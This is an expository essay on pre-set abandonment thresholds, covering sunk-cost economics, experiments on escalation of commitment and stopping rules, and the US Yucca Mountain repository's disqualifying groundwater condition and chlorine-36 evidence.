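# Abandonment thresholds set in advance, and whether they hold once large sums are spent

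## Why a stopping point is set in advance, and why it is hard to keep

An abandonment threshold is a result, set before the main spending on a project, at which the sponsor commits to stop the project or withhold the product. The US Congress has written cost limits for weapons and spacecraft into law, medical researchers decide in advance which results would end a trial early, and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published levels of dangerous capability at which they would hold a model back. The sponsor makes this commitment when stopping would cost little, but has usually spent a good deal of money by the time it has to be kept.

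*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. On the day of the game there is a blizzard. The winner decides to stay home, but his friend wants to go because he doesn't want to waste his $12.

Suppose the friend had announced, when he bought the ticket, that he would stay at home in heavy snow. That announcement is an abandonment threshold. It needs a trigger, which is the measured event or value that counts as reaching it, such as a forecast of more than 20 centimetres. Without one, two people looking at the same snow can disagree about whether it is heavy. The $12 is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that he cannot recover whatever he decides next. If the buses stop running and he pays for a taxi to the stadium, he is escalating his commitment, which means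 continuing or increasing an investment after evidence that it is failing. If he had left the ticket with his sister and told her to give it away once the forecast passed 20 centimetres, he would have pre-committed himself, which means binding a later decision in advance by a rule, a penalty or, as here, a transfer of authority.

### The forward-looking rule

The standard economic advice to the friend is to forget the $12, which is gone whether he goes or not. In general form: continue if the expected value still to be gained exceeds the cost still to be paid. Call the value V, the remaining cost R and the sunk cost S. Finishing leaves the sponsor with V − R − S and stopping leaves it with −S. The sunk cost appears on both sides and drops out, so the sponsor should finish whenever V − R is above zero. (If stopping would release something the sponsor could sell, V − R has to exceed the sale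 price instead.)

Suppose a project is worth 12 when complete and nothing before then. The budget is 10, so the sponsor expects to gain 2. It announces that it will stop if the forecast total cost passes 12, since the project would then lose money. After it has spent 8, the forecast rises to 15. The forecast has passed the threshold, but the sponsor now has to pay only 7 more for something worth 12.

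| | Finish | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before any spending, had the sponsor known the cost would be 15 | −3 | 0 |
| After spending 8, counted over the whole project | −3 | −8 |
| After spending 8, counted from that day on | +5 | 0 |

The announced rule requires the sponsor to stop, which leaves it 5 worse off than finishing would. The two rules give the same limit only at the outset. Under the forward-looking rule, the limit on total cost is 12 plus whatever the sponsor has already spent, so it starts at 12 and reaches 20 once 8 is spent. A further overrun can raise the loss again. If the forecast total jumps to 24 when the sponsor has spent 14, only 10 remains to be spent and finishing still gains 2. The sponsor should therefore carry on, and it ends with a total loss of 12 even though each decision along the way was correct.

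Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, proposed looking at how money already spent changes the expected rate of return on the costs still to come. At the outset, the project's expected return was 20 percent on its budget. After the bad news, it was 71 percent on the 7 still to be spent.

### Why finishing need not be a fallacy

The sponsor who finishes at 15 does not seem to be committing the sunk cost fallacy, because this sponsor ignored the 8 already spent, as economists recommend. The announced threshold does count the 8, because it compares total cost, including money already spent, with value. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) makes a related point with a simulation model of repeated funding decisions, which produces what looks like escalation although nobody in the model makes a decision error.

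This difficulty is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when it was made is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The classic treatment is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which uses a flood plain as one example. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. If people believed the government would never build the dams, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will want to protect the houses later, so they build on the flood plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

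At every step, the government in this story weighs all the future consequences of its next decision. But Kydland and Prescott show in a two-period model that it leaves out the effect of second-period policy on what people do in the first period, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters. By the second period people have already acted, so this term drops out of the calculation. Choosing policy step by step is as good as committing to it in advance only if people don't adjust to what they expect later, or if their adjustments make no difference.

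People who propose projects adjust to whether they expect the funder to stop. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, model a bank that cannot initially tell good projects from poor ones. A good project takes one unit of capital and finishes in one period, while a poor one needs a second unit. Suppose a poor project returns 1.5 once finished. It is a bad investment at the start because it costs 2. But by the time the bank discovers its mistake, it has already spent the first unit, and spending a second will return 1.5, so it pays. The entrepreneur gains privately from a finished project and loses from one that the bank cuts off halfway. She applies for the loan because she expects the bank to pay for the second unit, and would not have applied if the threat to stop had been credible. Economists call the bank's position a soft budget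 constraint, which Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, defines as the case where an enterprise can extract more money afterwards than would have seemed efficient to grant beforehand.

If sponsors never keep their thresholds, the loss is larger than the overrun on any one project. Promoters learn to give low initial estimates, because the estimate matters for getting approval and hardly at all later. Some projects begin precisely because they will soon be too far along to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who recommended starting new plants quietly, so that by the time opponents challenged the licence "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

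An overrun alone does not show that the original estimate was deliberately low. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes a child-support computer system that California commissioned in 1992 under a three-year, $75.5 million contract. By 1995 the estimated cost had reached $260 million and the system was unfinished. The original figure may have been a bid designed to win approval or an honest mistake.

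Whether a sponsor should keep its word depends largely on whether promoters know about overruns in advance. In the worked example, if some projects budgeted at 10 will really cost 15 and their promoters know it, a sponsor that always finishes loses 3 on each. A sponsor that always stops at 8 loses 8 on each project that starts, but nothing on those the rule deters. Keeping the rule is therefore better only if it deters more than five in eight of these projects. If promoters believe the threat, it may deter nearly all of them, and the sponsor will seldom have to carry it out. The sponsor does worst if it always stops but nobody expects it to, because it then loses 8 on every project and deters none. If the overruns are honest bad luck, the rule has nobody to deter, and the sponsor loses 5 more by stopping than it would by finishing.

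In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, dividing the capital between two lenders helps make a sponsor's threat to stop funding believable. The first lender can no longer pay for the second stage alone and has to give up part of the return to bring in the other. It then has less reason to supervise the project closely, so the finished project is worth less and the second loan may no longer be worth making. The drawback is that slow but profitable projects also lose their funding. Maskin mentions a reputation for toughness as another possible remedy, but notes that its failure is simply an assumption of the models. Kydland and Prescott favour rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and arrangements that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that new rules for monetary and fiscal policy take effect only after two years.

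### When other people bear the harm

A cost limit protects the sponsor's or the taxpayer's money. Other thresholds concern danger to people outside the project, and for these the forward-looking rule must also subtract H, the expected harm to others if the project goes ahead. Continuing is then worthwhile only if V − R − H is above zero.

In another case, the value is still 12 and the budget 10, with no overrun, but the sponsor can test for the danger only when the product is nearly finished and 9.5 is spent. By then, V − R has risen from 2 at the start to 11.5. This is another, rather uncomfortable instance of time inconsistency, because an expected harm of 4 would have been reason enough never to begin but no longer outweighs the gain from finishing, even for a sponsor that counts all the harm as its own.

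Suppose instead that the expected harm is 15. Stopping is now right even at the last moment, since finishing would leave everyone together worse off by 3.5. But a sponsor that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, expects to gain 10 by finishing. If it finishes, the error arises because other people bear most of the harm, not because of time inconsistency.

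The incentive to continue is strongest just before release, when nearly all the cost has been spent and nearly all the revenue is still to come. As spending proceeds, the remaining cost R falls towards zero, while the revenue still to come, V, stays whole until the product goes on sale. V − R therefore peaks just before release, then shrinks as revenue is collected and drops out of V. A drug at the end of its trials is at this point, and so is an AI model at the end of its training. The results of safety tests on the finished product also arrive at this point.

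### Why people carry on even when they should not

Everyone so far has calculated correctly. People also continue when V − R is negative, and psychologists have spent several decades on why.

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, then found that both fell on the same weekend. They could not return or sell either trip, and they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer had a theatre sell season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with about 3.3 in both discount groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the second half of the season.

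Arkes and Blumer's best-known result is harder to interpret. Students played the president of an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. With 90 percent of the $10 million budget gone, 41 of 48 would spend the last million. When the same million would start the project from nothing, only 10 of 60 would. But the versions differed in more than past spending, since the million finished a $10 million plane in the first and paid for an entire $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a $10 million plane. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but now the cost still to be paid was ten times as large. The forward-looking rule calls for a comparison with people who could get a $10 million plane for $1 million without having paid for the rest, and no group was offered that. The broader finding does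 not depend on this experiment, however. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect.

Arkes and Blumer attribute this to a dislike of appearing wasteful, since stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted. They also found that students who had already sunk money into the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among those who had not. This matters for the worked example because the forward-looking rule depends on accurate estimates of V and R, and those estimates usually come from people who have worked on the project for years.

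Self-justification is the older explanation. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play managers investing a company's money. Those responsible for an earlier choice that turned out badly put more into it afterwards, apparently to prove to themselves that the choice had been sound. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes how a cycle can follow, since a larger commitment often does offer a chance of recovering the loss.

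The evidence for the role of personal responsibility is weaker than its fame suggests. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the study with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

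Career concerns can also make a stopping point hard to keep. Kelly and Milkman, in the encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, note that managers have to justify themselves to others as well as to themselves, and that observers tend to see a change of course as weakness and punish it. Someone whose name is attached to a failing project may therefore do better by letting it continue than by ending it. The field evidence comes from banks, where senior managers held on to problem loans they had selected, and a change of executives predicted that the bank would cut back on such loans. Kelly and Milkman accordingly advise giving the decision about further money to someone new. Experimenters have also tested whether managers keep to limits they set for themselves.

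A decision to continue a real project is harder to judge when the project is nearly finished. Kelly and Milkman report that people become absorbed in finishing for its own sake as the end approaches. But that is also when R is smallest and the sound argument for finishing is strongest. An outsider who knows only that the sponsor continued cannot tell which of these explains the decision. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) treats the opposite mistake, abandoning a good project too early, as equally common and potentially as costly as persisting too long with a bad one.

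### Five questions for each case

Motives are hard to establish from outside. The following are easier to answer from the record.

1. What was the trigger? A forecast cost above 12 is something an auditor can check. "Unacceptable risk" leaves the sponsor to decide what the words mean after the result is in.
2. Who declared it met? The project's own managers may hold the best information and also have the most to lose.
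3. Who could change it? If the sponsor can amend the threshold alone and at once, the threshold binds the sponsor only for as long as it wishes.
4. How much had the sponsor spent when the question arose? This indicates how strong the pull to continue was, and a threshold that held when little was at stake has not had much of a test.
5. What happened? The sponsor may have kept the threshold. It may have waived it, leaving the words in place but setting them aside for this project, or rewritten it, for instance by rebaselining, which means replacing the original estimate against which a breach is measured. Sometimes nobody ever declares the trigger met, however bad the news. And sometimes the project stops for another reason, such as a change of government, in which case the threshold deserves no credit for the ending.

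## Experiments with managers who set their own stopping rules

In controlled experiments described in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found that senior executives who wrote a stopping rule before launching a product were not much more willing to abandon it when it failed than executives who wrote none. The executives showed a strong bias towards staying with failing products, which Boulding and colleagues tried to reduce with five decision aids.

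Neither better information nor having the executives commit at launch to a rule of their own did much to reduce the bias. The two most effective measures were committing them at launch to a predetermined rule they had not set themselves and giving the decision to a new person once the results were in. The second worked marginally better. Some of the bias remained with every measure.

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, adapted the task for business students. The participant manages a new product at the Quality Valve Company, which makes emission valves for the car industry. The participant reads a summary of the investment, the main competitor, the financial forecasts and four uncertainties, such as the market's growth rate and the company's initial market share, and then decides whether to launch. Two years later in the story, the product has won less of the market than planned and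 its share is slipping, and the participant must decide whether to keep investing.

### Why a manager's own rule might fail

A self-written rule can fail in at least two ways. The manager may set the limit so low that a bad result still stays above it, as when an executive who expects 30 percent of the market promises to stop below 5 percent. Or the manager may set a sensible limit, see the product fall below it and carry on anyway. In the first case, someone else should choose the limit. A better limit won't help in the second case, where someone else needs the authority to apply it.

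The predetermined rule directly addresses only the first problem, managers' choice of limit. It worked better than the self-written rule, which suggests that this choice was partly to blame. But it did not remove the bias entirely, so some executives presumably carried on despite a rule they had accepted.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had found a more encouraging result. They compared several ways of reducing commitment to a losing course, and minimum targets set in advance were among the three that worked best. This looks like a contradiction, since a minimum target is nearly the same as a stopping rule.

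The two teams may disagree partly because they compared different remedies. Another of Simonson and Staw's leading techniques, making a bad outcome less threatening to the manager, leaves the same person in charge. Boulding and colleagues also tested replacing the manager, and a target that ranks high among mild remedies can still look weak beside a stronger one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Boulding and colleagues also found that self-written rules did little in absolute terms. The level of the target matters too, since a demanding minimum might change managers' decisions where a lenient one would not.

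Simonson and Staw's wider results are also in some doubt. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021 to reproduce the effects of holding managers accountable for how they decide or for how things turn out. Their first experiment followed the original materials as closely as possible but did not find the original effects. The attempt concerned accountability, so it is not direct evidence against minimum targets, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the original ranking.

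### When the result falls just short of the limit

How far the result is from the limit may matter more than either team's comparison shows. Liang gave some participants a minimum market share and others none, and set the product's share just below that minimum. Half the participants had launched the product themselves, and the other half took over a product that someone else had approved, launched and managed.

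In the first experiment, with 128 MBA students, the minimum was 25 percent and the product's share had fallen to 23.75 percent. In the second, with 129 students, the minimum was 10 percent and the share had fallen to 9.5 percent. The instructions in the second experiment were explicit that the company should terminate the project below the minimum. The table gives the percentage who chose to continue. (It leaves out the few who had decided against launching in the first place.)

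| | Minimum 25%, result 23.75% | Minimum 10%, result 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Launched the product, had a minimum | 76.7 | 65 |
| Launched the product, had no minimum | 66.7 | 60 |
| New to the product, had a minimum | 68.8 | 56 |
| New to the product, had no minimum | 35.5 | 25 |

In every row with a minimum, the product had failed the test, yet most people continued. They were also more likely to continue than people who had no minimum. With both kinds of participant combined, 72.6 percent of those with a minimum continued in the first experiment, compared with 50.8 percent of those without one. In the second experiment, the figures were 60 and 42.9 percent, a difference that was only marginally significant.

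The newcomers' results are the most surprising, because they had no launch decision to defend and had spent nothing in the scenario. Most newcomers stopped the product when there was no minimum but kept it going when there was one. Among those who had launched the product, the minimum made no significant difference. These results do not establish that a stopping rule misleads newcomers in particular, because Liang's regression did not test whether the effect differed between the groups. With about 30 people in each group of the first experiment, chance could account for that difference.

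Liang's explanation is that the minimum becomes a goal. It is almost within reach, unlike the distant original sales target, and people try harder as they approach a goal. In 1932 the psychologist Clark Hull observed that rats ran faster through a maze as they neared the end. The participants' ratings fit this account. On a nine-point scale, newcomers in the first experiment rated the product's performance as less bad when they had a minimum (4.64 against 5.44) and the objective as more attainable (5.57 against 4.53).

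A less psychological explanation fits those ratings equally well. A newcomer can learn from a 25 percent minimum what the company considers tolerable, and can then reasonably infer that 23.75 percent is not a disaster. Someone who hasn't seen the minimum can compare the result only with the original, much more optimistic plan. Participants may therefore have learned something true from the minimum and then ignored what it required of them. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, but under either one the minimum failed to work as a limit.

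Both products missed the minimum by the same proportion, one twentieth. Liang meant the second experiment to present a more severe failure, but lowered the minimum along with the result, so nobody faced a result far below the minimum. A rule may still work well when a product fails badly, which would make these results compatible with Boulding and colleagues' findings on predetermined rules. Liang does not establish how close to the minimum a result has to be for the effect to appear.

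Managers can also find excuses for a result that narrowly misses the threshold. In Liang's first case, the product lost ground because a few small competitors had cut their prices, which a hopeful manager could easily treat as temporary. A sponsor who expects close results could specify in advance how the rule will treat measurement error and temporary setbacks, which would leave less room for argument. That would not have been enough for the participants in the second experiment, who already had a clear number and a clear instruction.

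All of these people were students working on a case for about half an hour. Liang cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which found no difference in escalation between undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals. This suggests that the bias isn't specific to students, but it doesn't show that remedies work equally well on all three groups. Liang's participants also only read about the minimum in the case, while the executives studied by Boulding and colleagues had committed themselves to their rule.

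Companies may rarely use such rules. Liang reports that Sarangee and colleagues, studying product development teams in 2014, found no team that said it used stopping rules to limit escalation.

### How early beliefs affect the reading of later evidence

A manager who reads bad news as better than it is may not change the decision when more bad news arrives. This would help explain why better information had so little effect on the executives. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) investigates where this misreading comes from.

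Biyalogorsky and colleagues distinguish three explanations for escalation. A manager may understand the bad news but continue because of having been publicly involved in the launch, perhaps for fear of losing face. Involvement in the launch may instead distort how the manager reads the news. Or the manager's early optimism about the product may cause the distortion, whether or not the manager had any part in launching it. These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice because the person who launches a product is usually also optimistic about it. The researchers therefore varied involvement and initial optimism separately, along with how badly the product did, and measured managers' beliefs before and after the news.

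Their model starts from a manager's beliefs about separate market factors, such as market share and growth. Call the belief about one factor *b* and the importance the manager attaches to it *w*. The manager's overall opinion of the product, *O*, is the sum of each *b* multiplied by its *w*. When new information *n* about a factor arrives, the manager's updated belief is

*b′* = α₁*n* + α₂*b* + α₃*O*

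The first two terms describe sensible learning, in which the manager weighs the new figure and the old belief by how reliable each is. The third term describes a bias, in which the manager's general enthusiasm for the product raises the estimate of a particular fact about it. For an unbiased manager, α₃ would be zero.

Suppose a manager expected a market share of 30 percent and new data indicate 20 percent. If the two figures are equally reliable, the manager should revise the estimate to 25 percent. If enthusiasm for the product adds 2 points, the manager estimates 27 percent instead.

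Biyalogorsky and colleagues also conjectured that managers might change the weights, treating a factor as less important when their belief about it falls. In the example, a manager disappointed by market share would decide that it had never mattered that much and look to growth instead. New information should change the weights only if it shows that the market works differently from how the manager had thought.

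In the experiments, managers escalated even when they had not been involved in the first decision. The main driver was their improper use of early positive beliefs when negative information came in. This is a problem for the older explanation, that people escalate to justify their own choices, and it changes what one should expect from a stopping rule. A rule such as "stop if we no longer expect to make a profit" depends on the manager's beliefs, so early optimism can affect both whether the trigger is judged to be met and whether anyone obeys the rule. A rule such as "stop if measured market share is below 25 percent" compares the new figure directly with the limit, so optimism doesn't affect whether the product has met the trigger, though it can still affect whether anyone obeys the rule, as Liang's experiments suggest.

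### Giving the decision to someone new

Bringing in a new decision-maker was the most effective of the five aids, but the findings on early beliefs suggest that this works only if the new person doesn't already share the manager's optimism. A colleague who has spent two years hearing how promising the product is may have acquired that optimism without ever having made a decision about the product. Someone from outside the project would be a better choice than the manager's deputy.

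Evidence from working organisations is similar but less clear. In the banks described in the previous section, a change of executives predicted cuts to problem loans. Most advice on escalation rested on experiments with students, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested two recommendations inside a functioning organisation. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. The other recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure, did not help.

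In Liang's experiments, bringing in a new person helped less when the product had narrowly missed a minimum set in advance. In the first experiment, a newcomer reduced the share who continued from 66.7 to 35.5 percent when there was no minimum. When the product had narrowly missed one, the share fell only from 76.7 to 68.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Combining a minimum with a new person, the two best remedies in Boulding and colleagues' work, therefore doesn't necessarily work better than using one of them. Liang also cites Conlon and Garland, who had found that people are drawn to continue a nearly finished project whether or not they were responsible for it, so a late newcomer may be too.

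Replacing the manager when the threshold is crossed also creates an incentive problem that these experiments don't capture. The experimenter announces the market share in the laboratory, but in a company the figures often come from the manager who would be replaced. That manager has a reason to delay a bad figure, or to find a way of measuring that keeps it above the threshold. The handover is therefore safer if it happens on a fixed date, or if someone else produces the figures.

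### How dependable the bias is

These remedies assume that managers escalate, and the evidence for that depends a good deal on how one defines escalation. Before the partial and failed replications of Staw's experiment described earlier, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, obtained the original materials from Staw and changed the subject from research spending to advertising and product design. Their participants first gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two.

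In Staw's study, people who had made the first choice put 64.8 percent of the new money into their original division after bad results and 46 percent after good ones. In the first experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the figures were 57.8 and 58.8 percent. Across seven comparisons with a total of 365 participants, people reinvested an average of 54.1 percent after bad results, and the average after good results works out to 55.2 percent. Five of the seven comparisons went in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the other two were not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication in which 96 people, in the condition where Staw had found the strongest effect, reinvested only 46 percent after bad results.

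Another, more basic objection is that Staw's participants did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the new money. Someone who put most of it into the struggling division might have been right, so the original result does not show that anyone made a mistake.

This objection is weaker against the product-launch experiments. In the situation that Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe, the manager receives one estimate of what the company can expect from continuing and another of what it can expect from leaving the market and using the assets elsewhere. If the second figure is higher, an outsider can tell that continuing is an error. Staw asked whether people put more money into failures than into successes, and the finding that they do has not held up well. Boulding and colleagues asked a different question, whether people keep a product they should drop,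 and a null result on Staw's question does not settle it.

In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that the students at first escalated their funding of a failing investment and later cut it back. They escalated less when other investments were available. A manager who has to name other uses for the money may therefore need less help from a stopping rule, although a single-product company has few alternatives to compare.

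### People who stop too early

A stopping rule can also keep people from giving up on a project too soon. Cohen and Erev (2021), in *Over and Under Commitment to a Course of Action*, studied a search task in which they could calculate the right stopping point. The participant draws balls from an urn one at a time, putting each one back. The urn is equally likely to contain 20 white balls or 15 white and 5 red. A red ball earns the participant 30 points and ends the round, while each white ball loses them a point. The participant decides how many white balls to accept before moving on to the next urn.

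Let *p* be the current probability that the urn contains red balls. The next draw wins 30 points with probability *p*/4 and otherwise loses 1, so its expected gain is

30(*p*/4) − (1 − *p*/4) = 7.75*p* − 1

Drawing again is worthwhile as long as *p* is above about 13 percent. It starts at 50 percent and falls with every white ball, to 15.1 percent after six and 11.8 percent after seven, so the participant should stop after the seventh. The points already lost do not appear in the formula. The project in the previous section became cheaper to finish as the sponsor spent more, but each draw in this search takes the same number of points. The best plan at the start is therefore still the best plan later, and a participant who departs from it is making a mistake.

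Cohen and Erev varied the pattern of losses while keeping the average loss per white ball the same. In one version, participants lost 1 point for every white ball. In the other, they usually earned 1 point for a white ball but occasionally lost 199. Some participants decided after each ball whether to continue, while others had to choose their stopping point before the round began. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which they stopped before or after the best point.

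| | Deciding after each ball | Planning in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Every white ball costs 1 point | 61 early, 33 late | 47 early, 47 late |
| White balls usually pay, rarely cost 199 | 26 early, 67 late | 37 early, 59 late |

People who decided as they went usually gave up too soon when the search was steadily unpleasant and went on too long when it was usually rewarding. Planning in advance reduced both tendencies, and a further experiment that directly compared the two ways of deciding found the same pattern. The people who planned had to submit a binding stopping point before each round, so the results don't show that they would have kept to the plan if they had been free to revise it.

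Bearden and Murphy had earlier proposed that the mere opportunity to reconsider makes people stop sooner. Suppose someone intends to stop after about 10 failures but picks a new limit after every try, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. One low pick ends the search, while a high pick only allows another try before the next pick. In Cohen and Erev's illustration, a person whose limits average 10 stops after 6.54 failures on average. But this theory can't explain why people in the pleasant version searched longer when they could reconsider. Cohen and Erev suggest instead that recent losses lead people to reconsider a plan to continue, and recent gains lead them to reconsider a plan to stop.

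On that account, a project is more likely to run too long if it produces encouraging results along the way. A drilling programme that costs money every month until it finds oil is likely to lose its backers early, so its sponsor needs a rule that keeps it going. A product that brings in some revenue every month while doing worse than the alternatives may keep its backers for years, so its sponsor needs a rule for ending it.

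Other experiments have found early quitting too. Cohen and Erev describe a study by Zikmund-Fisher in which three-quarters of the participants quit a similar search by the sixth draw, although the best strategy was to quit at the tenth. They also cite Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) and Heath (1995). Heath's work concerns budgets, which can make people stop too early because they have spent the sum they set aside, even when the next payment would be worth making. The announced cost limit in the previous section's worked example led to the same mistake. A limit on total spending is especially prone to it because the total keeps rising even when the project is going well.

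## Yucca Mountain: disqualifying conditions replaced during the project

The US government changed its stopping rule for Yucca Mountain after seeing results, which nobody in those experiments could do. It planned to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel in the mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1984 the Department of Energy published a list of conditions that would rule a site out. By 2001, scientists had found signs that the mountain might meet one of them, and the department replaced the list with a computer forecast of how well the finished repository would contain its waste.

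### The conditions of 1984

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste deep underground. Communities were reluctant to host a repository, so Congress created a selection process that was meant to be fair. The Department of Energy would nominate at least five sites, recommend three of them to the president for detailed study and eventually recommend one for the repository. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set the radiation limits, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would decide whether to license the repository, and the department would choose the site and build it.

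The Act required the Department of Energy to write siting guidelines, including factors that would disqualify a site. According to the department's *General Guidelines for the Recommendation of Sites for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2001), Congress insisted on a disqualification for population density and left the content of the others to the department. The department needed the NRC's agreement to issue the guidelines and promised to seek it again for any revision. Before agreeing, the NRC pressed for stronger disqualifying conditions so that bad sites would be eliminated as early as possible. These abandonment thresholds were promising at the start because they were public, they came before the main spending, and the department could not amend them alone.

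The disqualifying conditions, which are still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postclosure guidelines*, vary in how much judgement they require. A surveyor can check the one that rules out a site where any part of the repository would be less than 200 metres below the surface. Another rules out a site if earthquakes or fault movement would probably let waste escape, and competent geologists could disagree for years about whether it applies.

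The groundwater condition falls somewhere between them. It disqualifies a site if groundwater is expected to take less than 1,000 years to travel from the rock disturbed by the repository to the environment outside the controlled area "along any pathway of likely and significant radionuclide travel". Moving water is the main way buried waste could reach people, so slow water protects them even if the containers leak. The condition refers to the water's movement before any waste goes in. A travel time of more than 10,000 years counted in a site's favour.

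Whether the site is disqualified depends on the condition's wording as well as its 1,000-year figure. Nobody can directly measure how water moves over 1,000 years, so the travel time has to come from a model, and "expected" doesn't specify whose. Under "any pathway", one fast crack is enough to disqualify the site unless someone judges that it carries too little water to be "significant", and the condition sets no volume for that judgment. The NRC's licensing rule also used 1,000 years but let the commission approve a different figure. The department's version had no such provision.

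The department also had to be more confident that none of the disqualifying conditions applied before recommending a site for a repository than before nominating it for study. A site could therefore pass the early stages on limited evidence.

### One candidate left

In May 1986 the president approved three sites for study: Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Hanford in Washington State. In 1987 Congress amended the Act and ordered the department to end work at the other two sites and study only Yucca Mountain. Studying a site had cost far more than Congress expected. It probably also mattered that the speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington.

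The amendment left the groundwater condition unchanged but gave the department much more to lose by enforcing it. Suppose each of three sites has an independent 60 percent chance of passing. The chance that all three fail is only 6.4 percent, and the department can reject one and continue with the others. With a single site, the chance of having no suitable site is 40 percent, and a rejection sends the department back to Congress for a new law. The department would have faced this pressure even without committing the sunk cost fallacy, because it was comparing Yucca Mountain with no repository at all. It had also signed contracts to begin taking fuel from the electricity companies by January 1998, and the companies were already paying for the repository through a levy on nuclear power.

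Congress did keep a way out. If the secretary of energy ever found Yucca Mountain unsuitable, the department had to stop studying it.

For several years the department maintained that the 1984 conditions still applied. In its 1988 study plan, it adopted them as the test of suitability, except for the parts meant for comparing sites. In August 1994 it said it would use them as written, with the same exception, and in September 1995 it published its reasons for not amending them. In December 1996 it proposed new guidelines for Yucca Mountain that had no groundwater condition.

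### Chlorine-36 in the tunnel

In those fifteen months, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that rainwater had apparently reached the level of the planned repository within about 50 years. They had taken rock from the walls of the Exploratory Studies Facility, a tunnel nearly 5 miles long that the department was boring through the mountain. Some of the rock held unusually large amounts of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine. Cosmic rays produce a little chlorine-36, but nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s made far more from seawater, and it fell to earth worldwide. Rock with a large excess must have been in contact with water that was at the surface after the tests began.

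The draft report covered 52 samples and found the chlorine-36 clustered at five places along the first 3,400 metres of tunnel, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Tainted rocks found*. Los Alamos eventually had 288 measurements, of which 37 exceeded 1,250 atoms of chlorine-36 per million billion atoms of chlorine, the level it treated as a sign of bomb fallout. The samples came from 200 to 300 metres below the surface. Water seemed to be running down faults in places, although the project had hoped a softer layer of rock higher up would hold it back.

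This finding counted against the site but did not show that it had failed the groundwater condition. The chlorine-36 had travelled down from the surface to the repository, while the condition concerned water leaving the repository. That water still has to sink several hundred metres to the water table and then travel sideways to the edge of the controlled area. Fast routes above the repository make fast routes below it more plausible, but they don't show how long the rest of the journey takes. The quantities of water were also small, which matters because the condition depends on the word "significant".

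Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the finding, and the department asked the US Geological Survey to check it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. For the Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006), the team drilled 50 new boreholes across two zones where Los Alamos had found high values. Livermore's first method of washing chloride out of the rock pulverised the samples, releasing so much of the rock's own chloride that it swamped any carried in by rain. After the laboratories worked out a gentler method, 34 samples from around the Sundance fault averaged 326 on the same scale, and the highest was 615, about half the fallout level.

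Los Alamos still got high values, between 1,016 and 8,558, from seven pieces of core from a short side tunnel at the Sundance fault. Livermore got values between 226 and 717 from six pieces from the same side tunnel. The measuring equipment was probably not to blame, because the two laboratories' results agreed when they worked on extracts that the Geological Survey had prepared for both. The difference more likely arose before the measurements, from how each group crushed and washed its rock, from contamination, or from the particular pieces it used.

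Bomb tests also produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Water from faulted parts of the tunnel contained enough tritium to suggest that some of the water had entered the mountain after 1952. The two groups disagreed about how much tritium was needed to show this. The Geological Survey required 2.0 tritium units and Los Alamos 1.4, so Los Alamos found modern water in more places. But some readings were well above both thresholds, the highest being 10.3. The tritium results therefore support Los Alamos's general claim, even though the chlorine results conflict.

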